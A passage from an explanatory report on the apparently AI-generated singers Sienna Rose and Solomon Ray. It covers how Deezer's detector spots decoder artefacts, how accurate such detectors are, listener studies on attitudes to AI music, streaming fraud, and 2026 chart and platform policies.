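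A wish for privacy could explain the lack of interviews and concerts and some of the invented pictures, so these shouldn't count as three separate pieces of evidence. But it doesn't explain the detectors' results or the changes of style and race, which make it very probable that the recordings are AI-generated and that the woman in the pictures doesn't exist. Whether a human singer had any part in making the songs is still unknown.

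### Who runs the act?

Somebody uploads Sienna Rose's songs, chooses the pictures and collects the royalties. VOI mentioned the blue tick on the Spotify profile, but at the time the tick showed only that somebody had claimed the profile, not who.

Rolling Stone linked several of the songs to Broke, an American independent record company known for developing acts that have gone viral, but Broke's website did not list Sienna Rose. Nostalgic Records did list the singer, as a "London-based" artist and "a storyteller of the heart". The BBC contacted both companies, but neither had explained who Sienna Rose was by the time Eastern Eye published its article.

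The credits to Broke made some people more suspicious because the company also works with Haven. Eastern Eye reported that Haven released a song in 2025 with a copy of the British singer Jorja Smith's voice. The song was taken down, and a new version with a human singer reached the UK top ten. Broke was therefore willing to work with an act that had used an AI voice. But a company that looks for viral songs could have picked up Sienna Rose's after they became popular, so the credits don't show that Broke created the act. They also don't settle whether the singer is human, since Haven's new version had a human vocalist.

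Nostalgic Records' listing is similarly limited, because "London-based" comes from a promotional profile and the company gave no evidence for it. If either company has a contract for the songs, however, it presumably knows who signed and where to send the money, so the act's owner may be unknown only to the public.

The shared album is another possible lead. The owner of Let Babylon Burn might have worked with the owner of Sienna Rose, or a distributor might have attached the wrong name to a release. Nobody has shown that the Norwegian artist runs Sienna Rose.

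ZapTV's *Rising Soul Singer Sienna Rose Revealed as AI-Generated Fake* (2026) reported on January 15 that an investigation had revealed an independent production team behind the singer, but it named neither the investigators nor the team. It described six months of growing popularity, although the songs that made the act famous had been out for less than four months. Two days later, the BBC was still asking who Sienna Rose was, and RouteNote reported in September that the creator had not been identified. Claims that a production team has been exposed or has confessed should therefore be rejected unless they come with a name or a statement.

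Nobody can say whether presenting Sienna Rose as a Black woman was digital blackface, because that depends on the race of the owner, who is unknown.

Sienna Rose still had 438,000 monthly listeners in September 2026, about 90% fewer than at the end of January but more than the 324,000 Solomon Ray had when his album led the iTunes Christian chart. If each of her listeners played one song every four weeks, they would bring in only about £330 a week at the Velvet Sundown's rate per play, though repeat plays would bring in more. RouteNote found no known live performances, so the tour hinted at on the Instagram account apparently never happened.

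## How software recognises AI-generated songs

The best evidence that a generator produced Sienna Rose's songs came from detectors, but some news reports confused the hiss that listeners heard with the errors that Deezer's detector finds. The BBC report that FBC News republished attributed the hiss partly to Suno and Udio refining white noise into music, and said this process lets Deezer flag AI songs. But Gabriel Meseguer-Brocal, the Deezer researcher it quoted, was describing inaudible errors. The two are different artefacts, although they may sometimes share a cause.

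### Audible and inaudible artefacts

People can hear other artefacts besides hiss. In *MUSEBENCH*, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) found sung syllables that fit the rhythm but mean nothing, words with distorted pronunciation, piano passages with more than ten notes at once, and wind parts that leave the player no time to breathe. On songs with vocals, one detector they examined relied heavily on frequencies between 5,000 and 8,000 hertz (vibrations per second), which are well within human hearing. This range contains a voice's overtones and "s" sounds, which generators often reproduce imperfectly. The human Solomon Ray may have noticed something similar in the high frequencies of his namesake's vocals, but his description was too general to confirm this.

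Deezer's researchers look for small, narrow peaks at regular intervals in a song's spectrum, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency. Averaged over a few minutes of music, the spectrum usually slopes down from strong bass to weak treble. Tape hiss adds energy across a wide range of frequencies, so a human producer who adds it raises the slope without creating these peaks. An AI-generated song can have these peaks even if it sounds perfectly clean.

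The BBC had some reason to connect the two. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), by Darius Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and two colleagues, notes that the process behind the peaks can also produce an audible hiss. But the detector can pick up peaks too weak to hear.

### How a generator leaves regular peaks

A digital recording is a list of numbers that describe a sound wave. The sampling rate is the count of these numbers per second of sound, often 48,000. Many AI song generators first produce a compressed version with far fewer numbers per second. Another part of the generator, the decoder, then expands it into a full recording.

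The decoder usually enlarges the signal in several steps, known as deconvolutions. Each step is equivalent to inserting zeros between the existing numbers and applying a short filter that fills in the gaps. For example, an enlargement factor of 2 turns 3, 5, 4 into 3, 0, 5, 0, 4, 0 before filtering.

Inserting the zeros copies the spectrum to higher frequencies. At 6,000 numbers per second, a wave of 1,000 hertz and one of 7,000 hertz can produce the same list, because they differ only between the sampled points. The short list can represent frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, or 3,000 hertz, so software reads it as the lower wave. The enlarged list can represent both waves, and the zeros don't rule out the higher one, so both appear.

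The strongest part of the signal is often at 0 hertz. This is a constant offset rather than a sound, meaning that the signal's numbers don't average zero. The decoder's internal calculations tend to create such an offset, which appears as a sharp peak in the spectrum. Each copy of the spectrum includes that peak.

Suppose a decoder takes a signal with 6,000 numbers per second and enlarges it by a factor of 8. It inserts seven zeros after each number, which raises the sampling rate to 48,000. The new signal can represent frequencies up to 24,000 hertz, and the peak at 0 hertz now also appears at every multiple of the old sampling rate:

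0, 6,000, 12,000, 18,000 and 24,000 hertz.

This makes five peaks. In general, an enlargement factor of k gives k ÷ 2 + 1 peaks, with k ÷ 2 rounded down if k is odd.

In this example, a filter with eight equal values would remove the copies by cancelling every peak except the one at 0 hertz. But training sets the filter's values, and it is unlikely to produce exactly those. These filters are also very short, often only three, five or seven values long, so they affect broad ranges of frequencies and can't easily remove a narrow peak.

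Later enlargement steps copy the peaks that earlier steps created. Encodec, a decoder used in several music generators, enlarges the signal by factors of 8, 5, 4 and 2, or 320 in total. This gives 161 possible peaks, which are 150 hertz apart at a final sampling rate of 48,000 samples per second.

The mathematical argument applies only to simple decoders, and real ones contain other components that might weaken the peaks. The researchers therefore examined Encodec's output after each step and found peaks where they had predicted them.

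### Why the pattern can identify a generator

The positions of the peaks depend on the sampling rates and enlargement factors, which the developers choose when they design the decoder. Training changes the filter values but not these settings. To check this, the Deezer team trained a decoder called DAC four times. Two runs used the same music with different random starting values, and the other two used different music collections. The peaks appeared in the same places each time, and their heights differed only slightly.

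A company therefore can't remove the trace just by training its generator on better recordings. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026) likewise treats the pattern as a product of the decoder's design alone.

Meseguer-Brocal told the BBC that the errors have a "unique signature" that shows which software made a song. The published evidence supports a slightly weaker claim, because two generators with the same enlargement steps could leave the same pattern, and a company could change its pattern by redesigning its decoder. The researchers found clear patterns for DAC, Encodec and Suno, but less distinct ones for the other generators they tested. They couldn't compare the Suno and Udio patterns with the decoders that produced them because both companies keep their designs private.

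### How well Deezer's methods did in its own tests

If most of the human songs in a test are classical and most of the AI songs are rap, a detector can get a high score just by telling classical music from rap. Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025), in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, avoided this by using the same music for the human and AI examples. They took 25,000 human tracks from the Free Music Archive, a public collection, and ran each one through nine compression and decoding set-ups. The original and rebuilt versions had the same melody, performance and file quality, so the main difference between them was the trace left by the decoder.

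The detector was right 99.8% of the time on snippets less than a second long. It also recognised 99.9% of 2,500 snippets from songs that the generator MusicGen had produced from text descriptions.

The later method, from *A Fourier Explanation*, is much simpler. It averages a recording's spectrum over time to blur out the melody, subtracts the smooth background and classifies the recording by the remaining peaks. The researchers trained it on human tracks from FMA and songs from one version each of Suno and Udio, then tested it on other versions too.

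| Recordings | In the training data? | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Human tracks from FMA | Yes | 99.97% |
| Suno v3.5 | Yes | 100% |
| Suno v3 | No | 100% |
| Suno v2 | No | 99.90% |
| Udio, 130-second version | Yes | 100% |
| Udio, 32-second version | No | 39.83% |

The test songs were separate from the training songs in every row. The researchers suspected that Udio had changed its decoder between the two versions, which would have moved the peaks. A much larger detector, SpecTTTra, had recognised 96% of those songs in an earlier test, so they still contained other clues. Human listeners had found the same Udio version the hardest to recognise.

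When these detectors fail, they usually mistake AI music for human music. In the first Deezer paper, a detector trained on one family of decoders recognised almost none of the audio from other families. Some ordinary changes to the audio had a similar effect, while accuracy on human recordings stayed high. Afchar and colleagues concluded that the detector detects familiar traces and classifies a song as human if it finds none. A missing AI tag is therefore much weaker evidence that a song is human-made than a tag is that it is AI-generated.

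*The AI music arms race* (2025), a study of 30,000 tracks, found that simple changes to the audio could also fool a commercial detector. Training on altered recordings or on a new generator's songs can restore accuracy, but Afchar and colleagues expected that another unfamiliar case would always follow, and compared the work to updating antivirus software.

### Independent tests in 2026

Liu and colleagues tested 11 detectors on 361,166 tracks, including music from ten generators. On ten-second clips, Deezer's published method missed 2.8% of the AI music and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the human music. On 30-second clips, the rates fell to 1.2% and 0.66%. This improvement is expected because the method needs time to average out the melody.

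The researchers then removed one generator at a time from the training data. The method still missed only 1.7% of Suno's songs, but it missed 61% of Udio's and 97% of those from Google's Lyria RealTime. Deezer also found that the method can fail badly on an unfamiliar decoder.

In Liu and colleagues' most worrying result, five of nine detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of human recordings as AI-generated. The set contained 8,672 FMA tracks uploaded before 2010, when none of these generators existed. ResNet18+Spec, which had made almost no errors in the main test, flagged 72% of them. These five detectors had probably learned to recognise the particular human recordings in their training data as well as traces of AI, so they misclassified unfamiliar human recordings. Deezer's method had the lowest error rate, 5.6%, but Liu and colleagues cautioned that this may partly reflect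 its tendency to classify music as human in uncertain cases.

*ArtifactBench* (Oh, 2026) reports a smaller test with 579 tracks. Deezer's public code recognised 97% of the Suno songs and 88% of the Udio songs, but only 33% of the songs from nine other generators. It also wrongly flagged as AI-generated 21% of a set of difficult human recordings from the web, though this figure is imprecise because it is based on only a few dozen recordings.

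The table shows how much the false positive rate of Deezer's published method depends on the human music in the test.

| Test | Human recordings | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* | FMA | 0.03% |
| Liu and colleagues, 30-second clips | YouTube and Jamendo | 0.66% |
| Liu and colleagues, 10-second clips | YouTube and Jamendo | 2.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, older music | FMA, uploaded before 2010 | 5.6% |
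| Oh | FMA | 2.0% |
| Oh, difficult cases | Web | 21% |

The tests also used different training data and different cut-offs for flagging a song, so the music doesn't explain all of the variation.

Commercial detectors can do worse than their makers claim. Ircam, a French music research institute, advertises its Ircam Amplify detector as 99% accurate with less than 1% false positives. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it missed 29% of the AI music and wrongly flagged 9.0% of the human music. It caught all 250 Suno songs, and most of the AI music it missed came from a few other generators. The company's figure could be accurate for the generators it had in mind.

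None of these tests measured the detector that flagged Sienna Rose. *AI-Music Detection* (Afchar, Meseguer Brocal and colleagues, 2025), the notes to the public code, explains that the published method is only one component of Deezer's production tool and that the two can give significantly different results. The Suno songs in Liu and colleagues' collection also came from versions 2 to 3.5, all older than the upgrade that preceded Solomon Ray's first single. If Suno redesigned its decoder for that upgrade, a detector would have needed examples of the new songs to recognise them reliably.

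Deezer reports much better figures for the production tool. A spokesperson put its accuracy on songs from Suno, Udio and other major generators at 99.8%, according to TechBriefly's *Deezer targets 10 million fraud schemes with new AI detection licensing* (2026). Deezer's *Detect AI music*, a sales page, gives a false positive rate below 0.01%. That rate could be achievable, since a streaming service can analyse whole songs and flag only those with very strong peaks, but such a strict rule would miss more AI songs.

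### What a small error rate means at 90,000 songs a day

Deezer received over 20,000 AI-generated tracks a day in June 2025, or 18% of all uploads, and 60,000 a day by January 2026, TechBriefly reported. By June 2026 the number was nearly 75,000, or more than 44% of uploads, according to Deezer (2026). The company's chief executive put it at 90,000 in July, in RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026). In October it was nearly 90,000, which was more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). But AI music accounted for only 1% to 3% of plays on Deezer.

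These figures count only the AI songs that Deezer's detector recognises, so the true share could be higher if it misses songs from unfamiliar generators. Wendel also reported that Deezer had detected more than 42 million AI tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. Daily uploads can't account for all of them, because the total was 13.4 million in January 2026 and even 90,000 a day from January to August would have added only about 22 million. Deezer presumably also found AI songs among music it had received earlier.

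On a day when half the uploads are AI-generated, Deezer receives about 90,000 human songs as well. The number it would wrongly flag depends on the false positive rate:

- At 0.01%, the upper limit Deezer advertises, it would flag 9 human songs a day, or about 3,300 a year.
- At 2.0%, the rate Liu and colleagues measured for the published method on short clips, it would flag 1,800 a day, or about 657,000 a year.

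Even at the higher rate, about 98% of the flags would be correct, because so many of the uploads are AI-generated. But 1,800 musicians or bands might still have their work wrongly tagged as AI-generated that day.

The same error rate matters more when AI songs are rare. In 2026 Deezer released a tool that checks playlists from other streaming services. A reporter who tried it found no AI music in most of her playlists, but the tool marked 1% of her Tidal library as AI-generated, according to TechRadar's *What we're really fighting is people scripting computers*. If the tool wrongly flagged 2% of human songs, it would flag about 2% of a library with no AI music, so her result would not be evidence of AI songs. If the error rate were 0.01%, the flagged songs would almost certainly be AI-generated.

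Random errors can't explain the result for Sienna Rose either. With a 2% false positive rate, a detector would wrongly flag about one of 45 human songs, but Deezer told the BBC that it had flagged many of her albums and songs. If those flags were wrong, the songs would have to share a feature that misled the detector every time, such as an unusual recording process.

### What a detector can't show

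A human singer who used AI software to process her recordings could leave the trace that Deezer looks for. The first Deezer paper demonstrates this, because most of its "AI" examples were human performances that a decoder had rebuilt. The trace shows that a decoder produced the sound, but it doesn't show whether anyone sang or played.

Manuel Moussallam, Deezer's head of research, told TechRadar that the detector measures how strong the markers of AI are and flags an album when they are strong enough. It can't tell whether the markers come from the voice or the instruments, or how much of a song people made. These markers are starting to appear in human musicians' work as more of them use AI tools. Deezer is trying to analyse vocals and individual instruments separately, but Moussallam said it couldn't yet do so reliably enough to make these distinctions.

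Songs that mix human and AI work are also harder for software to detect. Liu and colleagues used an AI generator to remix human recordings, following suggestions based on professional musicians' comments. Deezer's published method missed 37% of these remixes, compared with 2.8% of the fully AI-generated clips.

A detector that works from the spectrum also cannot show who wrote the words. The result would be the same whether Townsend wrote "Find Your Rest" alone, with ChatGPT or not at all. *Double Entendre* (2025) describes another kind of detector, which transcribes the sung lyrics and combines them with features of the singing. It relies less on faint traces in the audio, so it works better on altered recordings. But lyrics and sound can have different origins, as in Xania Monet's songs, and a human singer could record words written by ChatGPT.

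Many detectors give a score instead of a yes or no. Afchar and colleagues warned against treating the score as the percentage of a song that AI made. A score of 90% describes how strongly the software favours the AI classification. The score may also be badly calibrated, so songs that score 90% aren't necessarily AI-generated 90% of the time.

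## What the two audiences knew, and what changed when they found out

Reports conflict on whether Sienna Rose's listeners knew she was artificial. Detectors provide good evidence that a generator produced her songs, but no evidence of what her listeners believed. Many people assume that most listeners did not at first realise either singer was artificial. Agustin, in *Sienna Rose and the AI that fooled our ears*, wrote that Rose had "fooled both listeners and celebrities alike" and pointed to her three million monthly listeners, but TechRadar reported that listeners were convinced she was AI.

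Neither statement came with a poll, a count of comments or data from a streaming service, and a listener count doesn't show what people thought of the singer. Reports on Solomon Ray also relied on individual remarks. The assumption may well be true of both acts, but the evidence so far is anecdotal.

The best anecdotes about Sienna Rose suggest that some listeners worked out she was AI, while others had evidently believed she was real. FBC News quoted an X user who was recommended Sienna Rose within two days of starting to listen to Olivia Dean, and who needed "a few songs to realise she's AI". A TikTok music critic called Elosi57 liked the music but found it uncanny, and came to the same conclusion after looking at the profile. Another person wrote on Threads, "Please tell me she's real."

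Christianity Today reported that one viewer of Solomon Ray's "Silent Night" video asked whether the music was AI. Another was sure it was, and wrote that the lyrics were beautiful but felt wrong coming from something without a soul. The human musician Solomon Ray told the magazine that it bothered him to see people "hoodwinked by AI". He guessed that most listeners would not notice the signs of AI he had heard.

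Even thousands of such comments would not show what share of listeners believed the singers were real. People who still think Sienna Rose is a real person have little reason to post about it, unlike those who have just learned she isn't. A better test would be to ask a random sample of her listeners to describe her before mentioning AI.

### What a listener could have found out

Solomon Ray's Facebook and Instagram pages described the voice as AI, but his Spotify profile did not. The companies' rules help explain the difference. Christianity Today reported that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had required notices on AI content since the previous year. Spotify had no such requirement. A listener who heard a song in a playlist and opened his Spotify profile would find the biography of a Southern soul singer, which would reinforce the belief that he was human.

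Sienna Rose's act gave Spotify listeners no notice of AI use on any page. Deezer had tagged some of her albums as AI-generated, but she became famous on Spotify. By late January, a curious fan could find both Deezer's statement and the unverified video denying it.

Solomon Ray's fans could find the words "AI voice" on Instagram, while Sienna Rose's fans had no such notice. Until the news coverage began, though, people who knew either act only from Spotify were in much the same position. Nobody has published how many of Solomon Ray's listeners also followed him on social media.

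### Unable to hear it, never thinking to ask, or not minding

A play count doesn't show whether a listener couldn't hear that a song was AI-generated, never thought to ask, or knew and didn't mind. Different evidence is relevant to each.

Blind tests measure whether people can hear that music is AI-generated. Deezer's 97% failure rate and the better results in Brazil both come from people whom researchers had asked to listen for AI. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2025) played four one-minute instrumentals to 152 people: a calm and an upbeat track from Suno, and one of each by a human producer using digital instruments. About a third of the participants had to identify the AI track in each pair.

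These listeners were right 57% of the time on the upbeat pair but only 14% of the time on the calm pair, where about 80% attributed the human track to AI. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so most of them probably heard a difference between the calm tracks and drew the wrong conclusion from it. The test used only one pair of each kind, so the calm result may reflect a human recording that sounded unusually synthetic.

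Blind tests can't measure how many listeners never wonder whether a song is AI-generated, because the researchers have already raised the question. The most relevant evidence is a November 2026 Deezer survey, in which 74% of streaming users said they didn't think their playlists contained fully AI-generated music. Yet when Deezer checked the playlists of more than 53,000 people who had joined from other services in October, nearly 57% contained at least one such track.

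The 74% and 57% figures come from different groups of people. If the groups had been the same, at least 31% would have had AI music without thinking they did, because the two figures add up to 31 points more than 100%. The real overlap could be higher or lower, since people who switch to Deezer may be unusually concerned about AI or may have larger collections than most.

False positives could also account for part of the 57%, since one wrongly flagged song is enough to include a person. At the 0.01% rate that Deezer gives as an upper limit, a collection of 1,000 human songs would have nearly a 10% chance of containing a false flag, and a collection of 5,000 would have about a 39% chance. Errors at that rate are unlikely to explain the whole 57%.

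It is also reasonable not to check whether a singer is human. A LaineyGossip writer found the Sienna Rose songs "pretty decent" at first listen and couldn't fault anyone for not checking. One X user began to wonder only after a few songs, which suggests that the question tends to arise when listeners hear several bland tracks in a row by the same unfamiliar singer, and that this may prompt a search when a single track would not.

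Surveys provide some evidence about people who know that music is AI-generated and don't mind. About a third of the Americans in Luminate's surveys felt indifferent to AI music, according to Michigan Public. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 61% of streaming users said they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity, down five points in a year. In the same survey, 41% of streaming users wanted to filter it out. Curiosity doesn't imply acceptance, and 54% of all participants thought it unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a whole track with little human involvement.

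The two acts' own figures are harder to interpret. Both audiences kept growing for a while after the news coverage, but the totals don't show how many listeners knew the singers were AI and didn't mind, and how many didn't know.

Townsend described thousands of grateful messages to Axios, but he is the only source for the number, and he didn't say how many of the senders knew the voice was AI. Those who wrote through Instagram could at least have seen the notice there.

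### Did the plays come from people?

Some plays come from bots, programs that stream songs repeatedly to collect royalties. Deezer's Manuel Moussallam said his team first wondered whether AI music was a new niche genre or appealed especially to young people. To find out how many people were seeking it out, Deezer removed the AI songs it detected from automated and editor-made playlists, according to Michigan Public. About 70% of the plays turned out to be fraudulent.

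Deezer repeated the figure in November 2025 as "up to 70%". In January, Deezer (2026) raised it, reporting that as much as 85% of plays of AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, depending on the month, compared with 8% of plays across its whole catalogue. In October 2026, Wendel was still giving the 85% figure for 2025.

Removing songs from recommendations also raises the fraudulent share of plays, because it takes away plays by people who would have heard the songs by chance. Suppose a song gets 100 plays from bots and 100 from people, half of whom find it through recommendations. Without the recommendations, the fraudulent share rises from 50% to 67%, even though the number of bot plays stays the same. Spotify kept recommending Sienna Rose, so a percentage from Deezer may not apply to Spotify.

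AI music wasn't the main source of fraud on Deezer either. It made up at most 3% of all plays, and in the worst month 85% of its plays were fraudulent. Even if every month had been that bad, fraudulent plays of AI music would have been at most about 2.6% of all plays, and other music would have accounted for about two-thirds of the fraudulent plays.

Deezer's finding describes millions of AI tracks taken together, most of which have never had a noticeable audience, so it is no evidence about Solomon Ray or Sienna Rose. Agustin quotes Clovis McEvoy, writing for the World Intellectual Property Organization, who says fraudsters now upload huge numbers of songs and stream each only a few thousand times to avoid attention. An unknown song that suddenly gets millions of plays would attract attention, so the usual scheme is a poor fit for "Into the Blue". That doesn't rule out bots, since McEvoy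 says fraudsters used to concentrate their fake plays on fewer songs.

The people who posted about both singers were presumably real, and bots don't explain why listeners were disappointed to learn the singers were AI. But a few dozen comments can't show whether people accounted for 50% or 99% of the plays. Only the streaming services could check, and none has published a figure for either act. Faking Solomon Ray's downloads, unlike faking plays, would require buying the songs.

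### What happens when researchers name the maker

Researchers can test whether knowing that AI made a recording changes how people hear it by playing the same recording to different groups and changing only what they tell each group. Stammer and colleagues did this with 178 people and 76 AI-generated instrumentals, half made with Suno and half with Stable Audio. Each person heard 18 excerpts of up to a minute and rated how much they liked each one, from 1 to 5, and the emotions they felt, from 0 to 100.

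| What the researchers told the group | People | Average liking | Average emotional intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI composed the music | 56 | 2.88 | 23.4 |
| The excerpts come from film soundtracks | 63 | 3.18 | 28.8 |
| Some excerpts are human and some AI; say which | 59 | 2.87 | 21.9 |

People liked the music about 0.3 points less when they believed AI had composed it than when they believed it came from films. The difference in emotion is less certain, because it nearly disappeared when the researchers averaged the ratings by person instead of by song. The difference in liking remained.

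Stammer and colleagues acknowledge that the soundtrack group is an imperfect comparison, because people often have fond associations with film music. Part of the 0.3-point difference may therefore be a bonus for films rather than a penalty for AI. The third group is more revealing, because people who only suspected AI liked the music no more than those who were sure of it. If that applies outside the experiment, the argument over whether Sienna Rose was real could have lowered some listeners' opinion of her songs before anyone had settled it. But the third group also had to search for signs of AI, which may itself make music less enjoyable.

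When the researchers then adjusted for people's attitudes to AI, personalities and musical habits, the gap between the AI and soundtrack groups shrank to 0.21 points and was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that attitudes to AI had largely driven the original effect. That conclusion is probably too strong, because random assignment should have given the groups similar attitudes, and the plausible range for the adjusted gap, from −0.02 to 0.43, still includes the original 0.3. The experiment was too small to establish whether the effect is modest or absent.

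People with a better opinion of AI liked the music more in all three groups, including the group who thought they were hearing soundtracks. Perhaps some of them recognised the sound of AI-generated music, or perhaps people who welcome new technology also rate unfamiliar music higher. Opinions have since worsened in the United States, where both acts charted. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 37% of Americans called AI a valuable tool for making music, down 17 points in a year.

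The choice of software affected ratings more than the description did. Participants rated Suno's excerpts 0.59 points higher than Stable Audio's, about twice the gap between the AI and soundtrack groups.

### Do people like music because it seems human?

The third group also rated each excerpt from 1, "definitely AI", to 6, "definitely human", although none was human. When Stammer and colleagues averaged the ratings for each excerpt, humanness and liking had a correlation of 0.78, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The excerpts that people rated most human were mostly the ones they liked best.

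The correlation doesn't show which rating influenced the other. People might like a piece because it sounds human, or they might assume a human made it because they like it, especially if they think AI music is bad. Production quality could also raise both ratings. Suno's excerpts scored higher than Stable Audio's on both humanness and liking, which is good reason to suspect this. Mixing good and poor generators in one set strengthens the correlation. The correlation is also based on average ratings for 76 excerpts, and it may be weaker within one person's ratings.

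*Beauty Is Human* (2026) suggests that people's beliefs about who made a picture depend at least partly on their taste. Participants chose a favourite from a mix of human and AI-made pictures. Among those who chose an AI-made picture, 80% of the people with the lowest opinion of AI art believed a human had made it, compared with 56% of those with the highest opinion. But people who disliked AI art also tended to choose AI-made pictures that looked human-made to everyone, so they may have been responding to how the pictures looked as well as protecting their opinion.

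Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri found the same pattern in music. Of the 34 people who preferred the calm AI track without being told its origin, 32 believed it was human. They also varied what they told people about the tracks, which gives better evidence about cause. When they described the calm tracks correctly, 41% of people preferred the AI one. When they swapped the descriptions, so that the AI track appeared to be human, 72% preferred it. But the descriptions hardly changed which music people thought was better at producing the intended mood, and more people in every group chose the human music.

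Soul was among the styles that seemed most human in Stammer and colleagues' experiment, with an average rating of 3.60. Swing averaged 3.74, soft rock 3.48, and dubstep, which came last, 2.54. This weakly supports the idea that people are slow to suspect AI in a soul song. The scale's midpoint is 3.5, so listeners were close to undecided about soul. Each style had only four to six excerpts, none with singing, and the differences between styles were not statistically significant overall. They were significant among the Suno excerpts alone, but only narrowly.

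### Sung songs and other experiments

*Moral echoes* (Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most like an encounter with one of these acts. The researchers recruited 400 people in the United States and Britain and told them the study was about memory. Participants read a biography of either a human musician or an AI model, then heard a song sung in Norwegian, which none of them understood. Both groups heard the same recordings.

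The researchers expected people to rate the songs higher when they thought a human had made them, but found no significant difference in liking, beauty, emotion or any other measure. With a neutral description of the maker, the songs scored about 4 points lower out of 100 on liking when people thought AI had made them. The plausible range ran from 10 points lower to 2 points higher, so a small penalty remains possible. Describing the maker as having caused harm had a larger effect, lowering liking by about 8 points for the human musician and 6 for the AI model.

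That second result may help explain the reaction to Sienna Rose. Participants in these experiments normally learn who made the music before they hear it, but her fans found out afterwards, when many had already pictured a real woman. They could reasonably feel deceived, and their disappointment may have been partly a moral judgement about the concealment. Solomon Ray's religious songs differ from the experiment in another way, because their words matter to the audience, while Fleckenstein and colleagues chose Norwegian so that the words would not influence listeners.

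Other experiments with identical recordings disagree, as He and Sun show in their review:

- Ansani and colleagues (2025) played classical piano recordings to 120 people, who liked them less when they thought an AI was performing.
- Shank and colleagues (2023) found a penalty for classical music but little or none for electronic music.
- Chia and colleagues (2025) played eight AI-generated pop songs to 64 people and found no general penalty. The songs produced more positive emotion when people thought they were AI.
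- Dunham and colleagues (2025) found that believing music came from AI lowered appreciation, more so among people who think only humans can be creative.

If the penalty is largest for music that people expect humans to make, it should affect soul and gospel. Nobody has tested this with soul or gospel singing, and in Stammer and colleagues' experiment the effect of the description did not vary by genre.

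### "Soulless", and the listeners who stayed

One Bluesky user quoted by FBC News had heard a couple of Sienna Rose songs and thought the music wasn't bad, but agreed with a remark they had seen elsewhere that "once you know then it sounds soulless". April Orgill had a similar reaction to Solomon Ray, whose song affected her less once she knew that nobody had lived what it described.

Learning who made a recording may change what a listener hears in it. According to Stammer and colleagues, people whom Ansani and colleagues misled about the performer reported musical differences between identical performances. Stammer and colleagues also cite an experiment by Tubadji and colleagues (2021) that came closer to Orgill's experience, because people rated the same pieces before and after learning their origin. They gave the AI pieces lower ratings once they knew.

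Wu and Holmes (2026), in work reviewed by He and Sun, found that people who thought a piece of music came from AI imagined fewer stories while listening to it, whether or not AI had composed it. Much of the feeling in a soul ballad or gospel song may come from imagining the singer's life, so listeners who no longer do so could easily feel that the song has lost its soul.

But an average penalty of 0.3 points out of 5 wouldn't drive most people away from a song they enjoy. One participant in Stammer and colleagues' experiment wrote that if music sounds good, "I don't mind if it was artificially generated". Sophia Omarji, a music psychologist interviewed in DW's *AI music creates unease as it tops the charts* (2025), said that knowing a piece is AI-generated can make a listener want to pull it apart, but that the enjoyment remains. In her view, knowing also raises the question of whether one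 wants to listen to such music at all.

He and Sun report that Edelblum and Poe (2026) found a similar split. People who said they were against AI music became less resistant after hearing it, but some remained reluctant to endorse or support it. Such a listener might keep "Into the Blue" in a private playlist and never send it to a friend. The removal of Sienna Rose's song from Selena Gomez's post would fit this pattern, although nobody has explained the removal. Because the Viral 50 took account of sharing, listeners who played her songs only in private would have helped her less on that chart than in her total plays.

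## How charts and streaming services treated AI songs in 2026

Three conflicting policies on AI music emerged in the week Sienna Rose became famous. On January 13, 2026, the day an X user pointed out her songs on the Viral 50, the music store Bandcamp banned AI-generated music. By January 15, Spotify had said it would not penalise such music. The next day, Sweden's official chart was reported to have excluded the country's top song on Spotify.

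### A ban, no penalty and an exclusion

Bandcamp, where musicians sell recordings directly to fans, prohibits music generated "wholly or in substantial part" by AI, according to The Needle Drop's *Bandcamp bans AI music from the platform*. Side-Line's *Bandcamp bans AI music uploads with new generative AI policy* reports that Bandcamp can remove music on suspicion alone. Solomon Ray's songs would clearly break the rule, because Suno generated all of the sound. Deezer's finding would be ample grounds for suspecting Sienna Rose's songs, even though nobody knows who owns the act. Losing Bandcamp would have done little harm to either act, since both became famous through iTunes and Spotify.

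Bennett (2026), in *Spotify won’t penalise AI songs as they take over playlists*, reported that Spotify would not penalise AI songs and cited Sienna Rose as an AI act that had fooled listeners. A Spotify spokesperson later said in Complete Music Update's *Eddie Dalton's actually quite modest chart success sparks further debate* that the company wanted to stop spam and impersonation rather than filter music by how it was made, partly because AI use ranges from mastering a track to generating all of it. Neither soul act clearly broke that policy, since nobody had shown that their plays were fake and neither was known to copy a real singer's voice.

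The Swedish song was "Jag vet, du är inte min" ("I know, you're not mine"), a folk-pop ballad credited to Jacub. It reached No. 1 on Spotify's Swedish Top 50 and No. 14 on the Norwegian one, according to Music Business Worldwide's *AI-created track blocked from Sweden’s Official Charts*. These charts rank songs by plays, so Jacub had a much bigger hit in Sweden than Solomon Ray or Sienna Rose had in the United States.

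MusicRadar's *It does not have the right to be on the top list* noted that Jacub had no social media profile, media appearances or tour dates. The journalist Emanuel Karlsten found that the name belonged to a team of producers connected to Stellar Music, a Danish publishing and marketing company. Two of them reportedly worked in its AI department, according to Mixmag's *Sweden's biggest track of 2026 so far banned from charts* (2026). IFPI Sweden, the record industry body that compiles the official chart, then excluded the song as mainly AI-generated. Karlsten's reporting, rather than a detector or a declaration by the producers, prompted the decision.

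The producers called AI a supporting tool in a process that people guided, and denied that they had simply "pressed a button". When asked whether Jacub was a real person, they gave a deliberately ambiguous answer, according to TechRepublic's *Bandcamp and Sweden Hit Back Against AI-Generated Music*. Townsend had been much more open by then, publicly describing how he generated Solomon Ray's vocals and instruments with Suno. That would have made Solomon Ray easier to exclude under the Swedish rule. Sienna Rose would have been harder to exclude, because no reporter had traced her songs to anyone. Neither exclusion would have affected Spotify's own rankings, where Jacub's song stayed.

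### Eddie Dalton and another misunderstood chart

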